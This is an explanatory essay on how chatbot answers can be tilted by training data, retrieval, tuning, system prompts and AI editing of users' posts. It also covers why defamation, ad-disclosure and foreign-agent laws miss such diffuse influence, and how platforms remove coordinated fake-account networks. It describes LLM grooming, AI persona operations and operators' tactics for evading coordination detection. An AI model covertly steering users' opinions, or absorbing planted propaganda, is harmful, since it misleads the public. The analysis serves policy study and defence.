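# Why laws about identifiable messages miss diffuse AI influence

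## How AI answers can be shaped without any single message carrying the influence

Diffuse influence is a shift in the overall pattern of many outputs that nobody can prove from a single output. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Whoever shapes such a model, or the material it draws on, can cause such a shift in what a great many people read. Much of the law on influence applies only to an identifiable message, meaning a particular statement, advertisement, image or post that a court or regulator can point to.

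Laws about identifiable messages suit cases like the fake news bulletin that appeared on Facebook in the last days before the Irish presidential election of October 2025. In the AI-generated video, a copy of a newsreader at RTÉ, the national broadcaster, announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and a copy of Connolly confirmed it. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views before Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account that had posted it. A lawyer can point to a specific file, a false statement in it, the woman it misrepresents and a count of views.

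Other fakes are harder to judge. In 2026, Ken Paxton, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, released an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered remarks that the real Talarico had made. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that the advertisement altered some of the wording and left out some of the context. People can disagree about how misleading the advertisement is, but it is still one video with a known sponsor.

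Suppose two countries dispute a dam that one of them has built on a shared river. The upstream country argues that the dam supplies electricity, and the downstream country argues that it will lose water. A chatbot gives both arguments every time it answers a question about the dispute, but over millions of answers it opens with the upstream country's argument slightly more often than it did a few months ago. Each answer is accurate, none is an advertisement, and every reader knows that it came from a chatbot.

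The order of two true statements can matter. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a long-established finding about human readers, that a headline can change how people read a fact without changing the fact. Ordinary quality checks on AI models are poorly suited to detecting this kind of influence. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026), which proposes a way to test how models present the same news event to different audiences, notes that tests for toxic language or factual errors do not by themselves capture subtle framing harms.

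### Where the influence enters

An LLM learns by predicting words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's guesses are nearly random at first, but training on millions of sentences adjusts the many numbers that make up the model until its predictions improve. The finished model writes an answer by predicting one word at a time. Since a sentence usually has several plausible continuations, each choice is partly random, and the same question can get different answers. A chatbot therefore has a spread of possible answers about the dam, some more likely than others, and influencing the chatbot means changing that spread. This can happen in four places.

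**Training data** is the text a model learns from before its release. OpenAI uses public web pages, material from partner companies, and text that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Any one web page is a tiny share of that, so an answer about the dam will seldom be traceable to a particular page.

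Several parties share control over this stage. Anyone who publishes on the open web contributes. Site owners can block GPTBot, the program that collects pages for OpenAI's training, and OpenAI itself filters out material such as spam and hate speech. Someone may publish material to change models' answers, a practice known as LLM grooming, and since 2024 researchers have gathered evidence that propaganda does reach models. But bias can also arise without anyone intending it. OpenAI does not intentionally collect text from sources it knows to be behind paywalls. If the downstream country's serious newspapers charge their readers while the upstream country's state news agency is free, the training data could favor the upstream country as a result.

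In **retrieval**, a chatbot fetches web pages while answering, to draw on or cite them. ChatGPT may do this without the user asking. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that when the system uses outside search companies, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries, and it may send more after checking the results. It can use saved memories about the user to rewrite the question. It ranks results by "multiple factors", which the page does not list. A question about who is right in a dispute over a dam could become a search for the dam's power output or for its effect on farms, which would return different pages.

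Publishers, search companies and the chatbot's developer each partly control what the chatbot retrieves. A government that wants its version of events to appear can publish pages for chatbots to find. A newspaper can drop out of the results without meaning to if its site blocks OpenAI's search crawler, which is separate from the crawler that collects training data.

**Tuning and the system prompt** are more clearly the developer's work. After the first round of training produces a base model, the developer adjusts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. In one, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In another, people give feedback on the model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Raters who like answers that begin with concrete benefits could push the dam answers towards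 electricity, even if none of them ever saw a question about a dam. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's published framework for model behaviour, acknowledges that training can "inadvertently" teach behaviour that conflicts with the framework.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or platform gives a model before the user's request. It is the easiest of these methods to use, since changing it means editing text and requires no retraining. OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An instruction that tilts answers by accident would not breach this commitment, nor does the commitment cover other companies' products. OpenAI says that companies building on its models can explicitly steer tone and even point of view, within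 safety limits.

Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that Anthropic updates it from time to time. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which applies in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions for chats with web search on, which may well include chats about a live dispute.

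**AI editing of users' own text** differs from the other three because the reader may never see a chatbot. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imagine a social network user who drafts a post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" for adapting teaching to individual students. The user clicks "Improve my post", and the AI returns a livelier, much more committed call to "embrace the potential of AI". The user likes it and publishes it. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before discontinuing it.

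The platform supplies the model and the instructions behind such a button, and the user decides whether to accept the result. Each user sees one edit and cannot tell whether the same model is nudging everyone else's posts the same way. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have examined how that could affect opinion across a network. People also bring their own text to chatbots, which puts the chatbot's developer in the platform's position. A study of ChatGPT use, summarised by the research institute Harvard D3, found that writing made up 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of those writing messages asked for changes to existing text, which includes critiques and summaries.

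All four routes can shape a single answer, and different companies may be responsible for them. One firm may train the base model, another may adapt it and a third may put it into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the leading models. Someone who noticed the answer's lean on the dam would therefore have trouble telling which route caused it, let alone whether anyone intended it.

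### Message rules, conduct rules and system rules

The Irish video can illustrate three kinds of rule. One is the message rule, a law that applies to an identifiable message because of what it says, who paid for it or how someone made it. Examples include a ban on deepfakes of candidates and a law against false statements that damage a person's reputation. To apply a message rule, an official has to look at the video.

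A conduct rule applies to how actors behave, such as running fake accounts together, whatever they say. Meta took down the whole RTÉ News AI account, citing its policy against content that impersonates or falsely represents people and organisations. That policy is a borderline case between a content rule and a conduct rule, because it still refers to content. A rule against posing as a broadcaster would clearly be a conduct rule, because it would apply to the account even if every bulletin were true.

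A system rule requires the operator of a service or model to assess and reduce the risks of the whole system. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, invoked one when it reminded the platform of its duties on election integrity under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that regulates online platforms and search engines. Those duties cover how the platform prepares for and limits risks to elections in general, so they do not depend on the content of any particular video.

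In the dam example, a message rule has no obvious message to apply to. A conduct rule might cover a government that ran a network of sham news sites to feed the chatbot, but not a lean that began with paywalls or raters' tastes. A system rule could in principle cover the lean whatever its origin, though somebody would still have to measure it and decide how much is too much.

### The five elements

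Rules about messages usually require five things: a speaker, a statement, an affected person or interest, a mark of unlawfulness, and a traceable effect. Some laws do without one or two of these. For instance, a duty to label advertisements can apply whether or not the advertisement changed anyone's mind. The list is still useful for testing any given law, because it helps identify which element is missing when someone complains that the law "does not fit."

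| Element | The fake withdrawal video | The chatbot's lean on the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Whoever ran the account | Web authors, search companies and developers all contribute; nobody wrote the lean |
| Statement | "Connolly has withdrawn" | None; the lean is a frequency |
| Person or interest affected | Connolly, and people planning to vote | The downstream country's case, and the public's understanding of it |
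| Mark of unlawfulness | A false claim and a fake broadcast | Each answer is accurate, unpaid and openly from a chatbot |
| Traceable effect | Almost 30,000 views of one file | A small change spread over separate conversations |

The missing statement is the most serious problem because the other four elements all refer to it. A court asks who made the statement, whom it harmed, whether it was false and what followed from it. If the speaker is hard to identify, legislators can, for example, hold the operator of the service responsible. It is much less clear what could replace the statement, and the arithmetic of a small shift shows why.

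### A shift from 50% to 55%

Suppose half of the chatbot's answers about the dam used to open with the upstream country's case, and after an update 55% do. Every answer, before and after, is accurate and sets out both sides. Each is easy to defend, because one argument has to come first.

A reader can learn almost nothing about the change from a single answer. The old version opened with the upstream case 50% of the time, and the new version does so 55% of the time. Someone who initially thought either version equally likely would, after reading an answer that opens this way, put the chance that it came from the new one at 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.50), or about 52%.

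The public effect can still be large. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* in December 2026. If one user in a thousand asked about the dam once a week, ChatGPT would give 1.2 million answers, and a five-point shift would reverse 60,000 of them each week.

Detecting the shift takes an output audit, a test that puts many set questions to a deployed AI system and measures the pattern of its answers. The auditor collects answers from the old version and from the new one, and compares the two shares. How many answers are enough depends on two choices. Conventionally, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real change of the given size (the power). *Sample Size for Comparing Two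 Groups* gives the standard formula for the number *n* needed from each version. With these figures it becomes:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)²

n = (1.384 + 0.594)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,565

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 to the 80% power, and 0.525 is the average of the two shares. A common variant that doesn't use the average gives 1,562. Either way, the auditor needs about 1,560 answers from each version, or a little over 3,100 in all.

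The required sample size grows quickly as the gap shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A table in *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 389 per group for telling 50% from 60%. Halving the gap to five points multiplies that by about four, and detecting a one-point shift would take some 39,000 answers from each version. An auditor who collected only 100 answers from each would miss the five-point shift about nine times in ten.

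These figures are minimums because the formula assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to slightly reworded versions of one question tend to resemble each other, so the true figures would be higher. The auditor also needs a fixed rule for classifying answers. A rule based on which case comes first is easy to apply, whereas judging overall tone would lead to some disagreement among the people classifying. A positive result would show only that the pattern had moved, not where the change entered, whether anyone intended it, or whether 50% had been the right share to begin with.

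Still, only the distribution of answers shows the change. If a complainant presented all 3,100 answers to a court one at a time, the developer could justify each one. Showing the change also requires answers from before the update, which an auditor cannot collect once the developer has withdrawn the old version.

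## Before 2017: rules for defamatory statements, paid advertisements and foreign agents

Three kinds of rules about messages were in force long before chatbots. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that harm them. Election law requires political advertisers to say who paid. In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires agents of foreign governments and other foreign principals to register and to label the material they distribute. The two disclosure rules apply even to true statements, so they come closer than defamation law to covering a chatbot whose accurate answers about a dam slightly favor one side.

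### Defamation

In the United States, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact to someone other than the claimant. The statement must also be "of and concerning" the claimant, meaning that readers could reasonably take it to refer to that person. The claimant also has to show fault and harm, although courts sometimes presume the harm.

The leading defamation case, *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), concerned an advertisement. In March 1960 a civil rights committee paid about $4,800 for a full page in the New York Times. The text said that police had "ringed" a college campus in Montgomery, Alabama, and that "they" had arrested Martin Luther King seven times. The police had gathered near the campus without ringing it, and had arrested King four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel.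 The advertisement did not name him, and only about 35 copies of that day's paper had gone to Montgomery County, but a jury awarded him $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment.

The Court's first ground was fault. A public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The newspaper's own files held stories that contradicted parts of the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. That showed negligence at most, because what mattered was the knowledge of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. Private claimants have had less to prove since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), but they must still show some fault.

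The second ground matters more for diffuse influence. Sullivan's witnesses connected him with the advertisement only because he was in charge of the police. Alabama's highest court had found this sufficient, reasoning that people usually attach criticism of a public body to the official who controls it. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that this would turn any impersonal criticism of government into a potential libel of the officials who run it. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, being the water minister would not by itself entitle someone to sue over a chatbot's unflattering account of the water ministry.

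Large groups have a similar problem, although in the best-known American case on group libel, *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction. Joseph Beauharnais, the president of a segregationist league in Chicago, had organised the distribution of a leaflet that accused Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes. Illinois fined him $200 under a statute against publications that portrayed "depravity" or "criminality" in a class of citizens of any race, colour, creed or religion. The majority reasoned that if a state could punish a libel of one person, it could punish the same libel of a defined group.

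The majority considered something like diffuse influence. A footnote quotes the scholar David Riesman on a "systematic avalanche of falsehoods" about groups and the deliberate manipulation of public opinion. But the jury only had to decide whether Beauharnais had distributed one particular leaflet. The majority also noted that a law against libelling political parties would raise quite different problems, because parties are open to public criticism in a way that racial groups are not.

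Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that criminal libel had always concerned charges against individuals, "not against huge groups". Later law has moved towards his position. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Beauharnais v. Illinois* notes that the decision was 5–4 and, after later precedents, "may retain little if any force". In civil suits, members of a large group usually fail because none of them can show that the statement was about them individually, though members of a very small group sometimes succeed.

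Defamation law does not cover general slant, because an emphasis is neither true nor false. Since *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a speaker on a matter of public concern is liable only for something that a claimant could prove false. The law comes closest to regulating emphasis through defamation by implication, which many American courts recognize when a writer selects or arranges true facts so that together they convey something false. The false implication must still arise from a particular text and be about the claimant. An answer that mentions a dam's electricity before its effect on farms implies nothing false about anyone. In 2023, courts began to consider the separate question of whether these rules cover a chatbot's outright falsehoods about named people.

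### Paid political advertisements

Disclosure rules for advertising apply whether or not an ad is true. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign finance law, requires a disclaimer on certain political communications, usually beginning with "paid for by". The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) lists the main cases: public communications that come from a political committee, expressly advocate the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, or solicit contributions.

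The FEC extended this regime to the internet in stages. In 2006, after a court held that it could not leave out all online communication, it added only paid advertising on another person's website. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) explains that most people can reach the public through television or radio only by paying substantial fees, while the great majority of those who choose to communicate online can afford to do so. Payment therefore distinguished advertising from other online activity.

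In 2022 the Federal Election Commission updated the test to cover messages "placed for a fee" on someone else's website, device, application or advertising platform. The adopted rule left out the words "or promoted", which had appeared in a draft and might have covered people who paid to spread a post that was first published for free.

A chatbot is presumably an "application" under this rule. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test labeled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. It said that the advertisements would not influence the answers and that it would keep them away from political topics. If it dropped the restriction on political topics and a campaign committee bought the slot beneath answers about the dam, the disclaimer rule would be easy to apply, because there would be a payer, a payment and a box on the screen with room for the words "paid for by".

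If an update makes the answer above the box open with the upstream country's case 55% of the time instead of 50%, and nobody paid for that change, there is no sponsor to name. OpenAI could print a general warning that the order of arguments may favour one side, but the warning would be just as true of the version before the update, and readers could not act on it.

A political committee can also influence ChatGPT's answers without paying for placement in them, for example by paying a firm to write web pages that ChatGPT later retrieves. The committee's own public website must carry a disclaimer, but the rule doesn't require a chatbot to repeat that disclaimer when it summarises the page.

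In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to clarify that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaigns. The petition drew more than 2,000 comments. According to the agency's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the FEC voted on 19 September 2024 not to begin making a new rule, reasoning that the ban already applied to every technology.

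The Federal Election Commission instead issued an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), which by its own terms "does not bind the Commission" or anyone else. The underlying statute prohibits candidates and their agents from posing as acting for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and prohibits anyone from posing as acting for a campaign in order to raise money. It treats a forged signature and an AI-generated voice the same way, but the offence is still impersonation. Even the 2026 advertisement in which Ken Paxton's campaign used an AI version of James Talarico might be hard to fit under the first prohibition, since viewers could know whose advertisement it was. A chatbot that favours one side of a dispute while openly being a chatbot is much further from impersonation.

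The EU's rules are broader. Most of Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages from anyone else that are both likely and designed to influence a vote or the making of a law. These messages are normally paid for, but a party's in-house campaign can also count. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, and a notice must give further details such as the amount spent. An advertisement about the dam could therefore fall under the regulation while parliament was debating a water treaty, even if it mentioned no candidate. A lean in a model's answers that came from newspaper paywalls or from the tastes of the people who rate those answers would not be covered, because nobody designed it to influence the debate.

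### Foreign agents

FARA comes closest to the dam example, since it concerns foreign governments' attempts to change what Americans think. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people must register if they act at the request or under the direction or control of a foreign principal and engage in certain activities within the United States. Those activities include trying to influence the American public about US policy or a foreign government's political interests. Foreign principals include governments, parties, companies and most individuals abroad. Some activities are exempt, including ordinary commerce and purely academic work. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

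On its own, FARA's registration requirement resembles a conduct rule because it depends on a relationship and an activity, but the Act's labelling duty is a message rule. The U.S. Code's *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023) requires registered agents to put a "conspicuous statement" in the informational materials they send out, and to file copies with the Attorney General within 48 hours of starting to distribute them. In the statement, agents must name themselves and the foreign principal, and tell readers that the Department of Justice has more information.

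Until 1995 the statute called such materials "political propaganda", a term that remains in the section's title. Before the change, Barry Keene, a California state senator, went to court over the term. He wanted to show three films about acid rain and nuclear war from Canada's National Film Board, but the Department of Justice had classified them as political propaganda, and he feared for his reputation. He had some evidence for this fear, since 49.1% of respondents in a poll said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown films with that classification.

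The U.S. Supreme Court's *Meese v. Keene* (1987) held that Congress could use the term "propaganda". The majority explained that the statute's definition included advocacy that was "completely accurate". It reasoned that Congress had required the films' distributors to give the public more information, without banning or editing the films, and that Keene was free to add his own explanation before or after a showing. The three dissenters thought the majority had ignored how people actually react to the word. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas* reported their view that the label's practical effect was to "taint the message".

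The majority in *Meese* noted that the constitutionality of FARA's registration, filing and disclosure requirements was not at issue. The case therefore did not approve FARA as a whole, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. It does show that FARA can apply to true statements. Canada's films about acid rain could be entirely accurate and still need a label, because the label concerns who is behind the material. Accuracy alone would therefore not exempt the chatbot's answers about the dam.

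The obstacle is finding an agent and some material to label, and it varies with the cause of the lean:

- If the upstream government hires an American firm to publish web pages, the firm has to register and label them. A chatbot may then absorb the argument and leave the label behind. The statute places its duty on the agent who transmits the materials and does not mention software that paraphrases them. The American firm Clock Tower X raised this problem in practice when it registered in 2025 for a campaign aimed partly at chatbots.
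- If the upstream country's state news agency publishes from its own capital, without an agent in the United States, the labelling duty does not apply, because it covers only agents "within the United States".
- If the lean comes from paywalls or raters' tastes, no foreign principal has directed anyone to do anything.

Before 1995, FARA also required agents to file a statement of the "places, times, and extent" of each distribution along with copies of the material. Congress removed that requirement from the section in the same amendment that dropped the word "propaganda". Even the old statement would have recorded only where the agent sent the material, which for a web page is little help in estimating how many chatbot answers later drew on it.

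The Department of Justice (2025) has proposed a rule to modernise the labels. It would define informational materials by their political purpose, regardless of how an agent transmits them. Broadcasts would need a statement at the beginning and end, and every hour if they ran longer than an hour. A post on a platform with too little space for the full statement would have to include an image of it. Each requirement depends on the agent having a post, page or programme to attach the statement to. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the department was considering a final rule with many but not all of the proposals, and had given no target date.

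### The five elements in each rule

| Element | Defamation | Political advertising | FARA labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Whoever published the statement | The sponsor | The agent, on behalf of a foreign principal |
| Statement | A false statement of fact | An advertisement | Informational materials |
| Person or interest affected | The claimant | Voters' interest in knowing who paid | The public's interest in knowing the source |
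| Mark of unlawfulness | Falsity, together with fault | A missing or false disclosure | A missing label |
| Traceable effect | Harm to reputation, sometimes presumed | Not required | Not required |

The disclosure rules don't require a traceable effect or an injured individual, so a complainant in the dam example would face two fewer difficulties. These rules are harder to apply without a speaker, because their purpose is to tell the public who is speaking. All three rules need a statement to judge or label.

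### The case for keeping these rules narrow

This narrowness is largely deliberate. In *Sullivan*, the Court feared that critics who had to guarantee every fact would keep quiet even about things they correctly believed, because they might be unable to prove them or afford the trial. The award against the Times was 1,000 times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute. Liability for slant would be worse in one respect, because speakers could not escape it by proving every sentence true. Readers may well want a slant, as when a newspaper in a farming region always leads with the water shortage.

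In his *Beauharnais* dissent, Black denied that any legislature had the power to choose which public issues people could discuss, and he thought the Illinois statute broad enough to make many of the world's great classics criminal. A rule against unbalanced answers would raise a similar problem, because it would need an official view of what balance is. On questions about the dam, a government would have to decide how often each country's argument should come first, and that government might have an interest in the river.

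Narrow rules are also easier to obey. A campaign knows when it has paid for an advertisement, and can find out in advance what the label must say. Someone who posts a political opinion for free can be fairly confident that the FEC's disclaimer rule does not apply. Nobody could have that confidence under a rule about cumulative influence, because whether a speaker had broken it would depend partly on what others were publishing.

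Disclosure is the mildest of these methods, but it has drawbacks. Keene's poll suggested that an official classification could hurt the person who shows a film as well as the government that made it. But the poll asked about a hypothetical candidate, and the U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence that the term had kept a significant number of foreign films from being shown. In the EU, however, Google and Meta both stopped carrying political advertisements as the new regulation began to apply, saying that its requirements were unworkable or too uncertain. A precise definition of advertising did not prevent this, though it did exclude unpaid political speech.

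These arguments weigh strongly against stretching defamation or advertising law to cover every slant in a chatbot's answers, but less strongly against other kinds of rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, written in 2026, objects that American authorities still pursue foreign networks of AI-generated personas case by case, under statutes not written for that purpose. It calls for federal legislation against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. Authorities could enforce such a law without finding fault with any particular post, and by 2026 the large platforms had been enforcing similar private rules for years.

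## 2017 to 2026: platforms act against coordinated fake accounts instead of content

Before the 2016 US presidential election, security teams at social media companies mostly looked for hacked accounts, malware, spam and scams. But in the Russian campaign around that election, many of the fake American accounts posted opinions that a real American could lawfully have posted. In April 2017 Facebook published a paper on such campaigns and said it had widened its security work to cover them. Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) calls that paper the first in-depth acknowledgement of the problem by a large platform.

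François, then at the research company Graphika, divided online deception into three parts. Manipulative actors knowingly run campaigns and hide who they are. Deceptive behaviour means techniques, such as automated accounts and paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. Harmful content is what the posts contain. One campaign can involve all three. In September 2014, Twitter accounts spread a false story about a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the hoax, but platforms and the US government took years to confirm that a Russian "troll farm", the Internet Research Agency, had run the accounts.

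François observed that governments had concentrated on content, perhaps because anyone can see it, while technology companies had converged on behaviour. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the working group that published the paper argued that much of what people call fake news may be protected speech in a democracy. This was a good reason to prefer behaviour. A platform that removed an opinion because Russians were posting it would also have to remove the same opinion when sincere users posted it, unless it had another way to tell the two groups apart.

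### Meta's definition and its changes

Facebook responded with a policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which it began to apply in 2018. The change log in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* shows that an early version defined this as the use of several accounts, pages or groups, working together to mislead people, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation. A later version added that operators had to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, pursue strategic objectives, and "primarily seek to manipulate public debate".

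The current version drops the references to strategic objectives and public debate. It covers "particularly sophisticated forms" of inauthentic behaviour in which false identities are central and operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The wider policy once also prohibited misleading people about how popular something was, but the deceptions it now lists concern identity and origin. The policy's focus has therefore shifted from influence towards lying about who is speaking.

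Meta says it enforces the policy regardless of content, but one clause depends on what a post says. That clause prohibits governments that have blocked social media for a sustained period from using their official bodies to deny the use of force in an attack on another state's territory.

### How a takedown works

Investigators first look for signals that link accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes these only broadly, as behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a more concrete example. Several X accounts had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. Any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but OpenAI judged from the combination that the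 accounts were probably part of one operation.

The investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts. In one case in the 2026 report, Meta traced a network to individuals in Israel and judged that they were selling influence campaigns, probably to several clients. The policy does not require Meta to identify those clients, whereas FARA does not apply until someone can show a link to a foreign principal.

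Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Facebook pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts from the Israeli network. The main accounts and pages posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Iran. Clusters of automated accounts posted AI-written comments under their posts to make the posts look popular and extend their reach. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the network criticised candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of the country.

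About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of its pages. The operators spent about $100 on advertising. Follower counts do not measure how many real people read the posts or believed them.

Finally, Meta publishes its findings, shares technical indicators that other companies and researchers can use to find related activity, and watches for the network's return. Operators often return. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, went quiet on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It came back in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta concludes that disruption usually displaces such operations and rarely ends them.

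### Removing true posts because of who pretends to post them

Another network in the same report shows why this approach improved on rules about messages. Meta attributed it to a Russian public relations firm and ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state. In the United States, the network promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, and ran surveys on whether Americans viewed him positively. A defamation court would have found nothing false in the articles. Meta could remove the network without deciding whether the articles were accurate or whether Dmitriev deserved the attention.

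The policy would also work for some versions of the dam dispute. If the upstream government ran 500 accounts in the names of invented farmers who praised the dam, Meta could remove them all, even if every statement about electricity was accurate. But the policy applies only to accounts, and only when they coordinate and deceive people about who runs them. The government's water ministry could make the same statements under its own name without breaching the policy.

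Platforms rely heavily on deception about identity to decide which campaigns to act against, because coordination is also common in legitimate politics. Parties and charities, for example, ask supporters to post on the same day. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), Facebook's head of security policy at the time, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. In 2021 Facebook extended its approach to some groups of real people, but Robertson's *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* indicates that they had to be breaking the platform's other rules together.

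### AI personas that adapt to their targets

Repetition often exposed older fake accounts. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Chinese state-backed accounts reused stock photographs and posted identical lines. Generative AI can give every account its own face, history and style at little cost.

According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI company, describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses AI to run personas tailored to individual targets. The Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, who studied the documents, were struck by the personas' ability to adapt as they interacted with people. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) puts the leak at 399 pages and dates the first public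 report to 5 August 2025.

The documents also list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The dossiers are evidence of interest in these people, but not of a campaign against them. Company documents may exaggerate what a product can do. GoLaxy denied the allegations, and Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct control by the Chinese government.

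If the system works as described, Meta's policy would still apply to it, since the personas are false identities under common control. That control would be hard to prove, because personas that write differently, keep different hours and respond to different people leave fewer similarities to find. But they still need accounts, devices and internet connections, and an operator has to hide the links between those as well.

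Meta maintains that its detection methods still work against operations that use AI. Every network it disrupted and described in the 2026 report used some generative AI, and Meta found them through behavioural and technical signals. This shows AI does not make an operation undetectable, but the report covers only networks Meta caught, so it cannot show what share Meta missed. Meta also expects the defenders' advantage to last only a limited time.

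OpenAI has evidence that social media platforms lack, because some operators plan their campaigns with ChatGPT. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first, probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments, prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write comments in the voices of various Americans. The comments argued that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted these comments with links to legitimate news stories.

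The same operators had ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report recommended building believable personas around daily life, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so Facebook would not detect coordination. In the second cluster, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy, one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

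OpenAI has an interest in this subject, because it depends on data centres and a related network of X accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. But it did not exaggerate the campaigns' success. It found that most posts got little or no engagement, and it placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. It also called the debate about AI and technology policy legitimate. A conduct rule suits this situation well, because platforms can remove accounts that pose as Americans without stopping anyone else from complaining about their bills.

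### Websites that need no fake accounts

An operator can also stop using fake personas. In 2022, researchers described well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed from pro-Western operations linked to the Pentagon. Renée DiResta, one of those researchers, has since examined seven newer websites that appear to continue that work. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) found that their operators bought advertisements and did not seem to rely on fake personas for promotion. Posts by the sites' main X accounts gathered more than 67 million views.

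The sites only partly disclose who owns them. Two have notices saying they receive US government funding, but neither notice mentions the military. DiResta found that a Pentagon contractor was running Google advertisements for all seven, though this does not prove who controlled editorial decisions. Meta also flagged several of the sites' advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer. Those advertisements broke a rule about messages, and the sites could comply by adding the disclaimer.

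One site, Entorno Diario, was aimed at readers in Latin America. DiResta recovered 553 of its web pages and found that about 70% of the articles mentioned China or Chinese entities. None seemed to present China's involvement in the region favourably. But DiResta checked 42 of the articles with the help of two language models and found only one major factual error, a confusion between two criminal groups. The slant came from the choice of subjects and from placing facts side by side. One article linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take the victim to a hospital further away.

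Some suspicious readers asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether Entorno Diario's claims were true. Grok checked each claim separately, and in the replies DiResta reviewed, it never identified the sites as US government-funded outlets. DiResta concludes that propaganda of this kind "cannot be fully evaluated one claim at a time".

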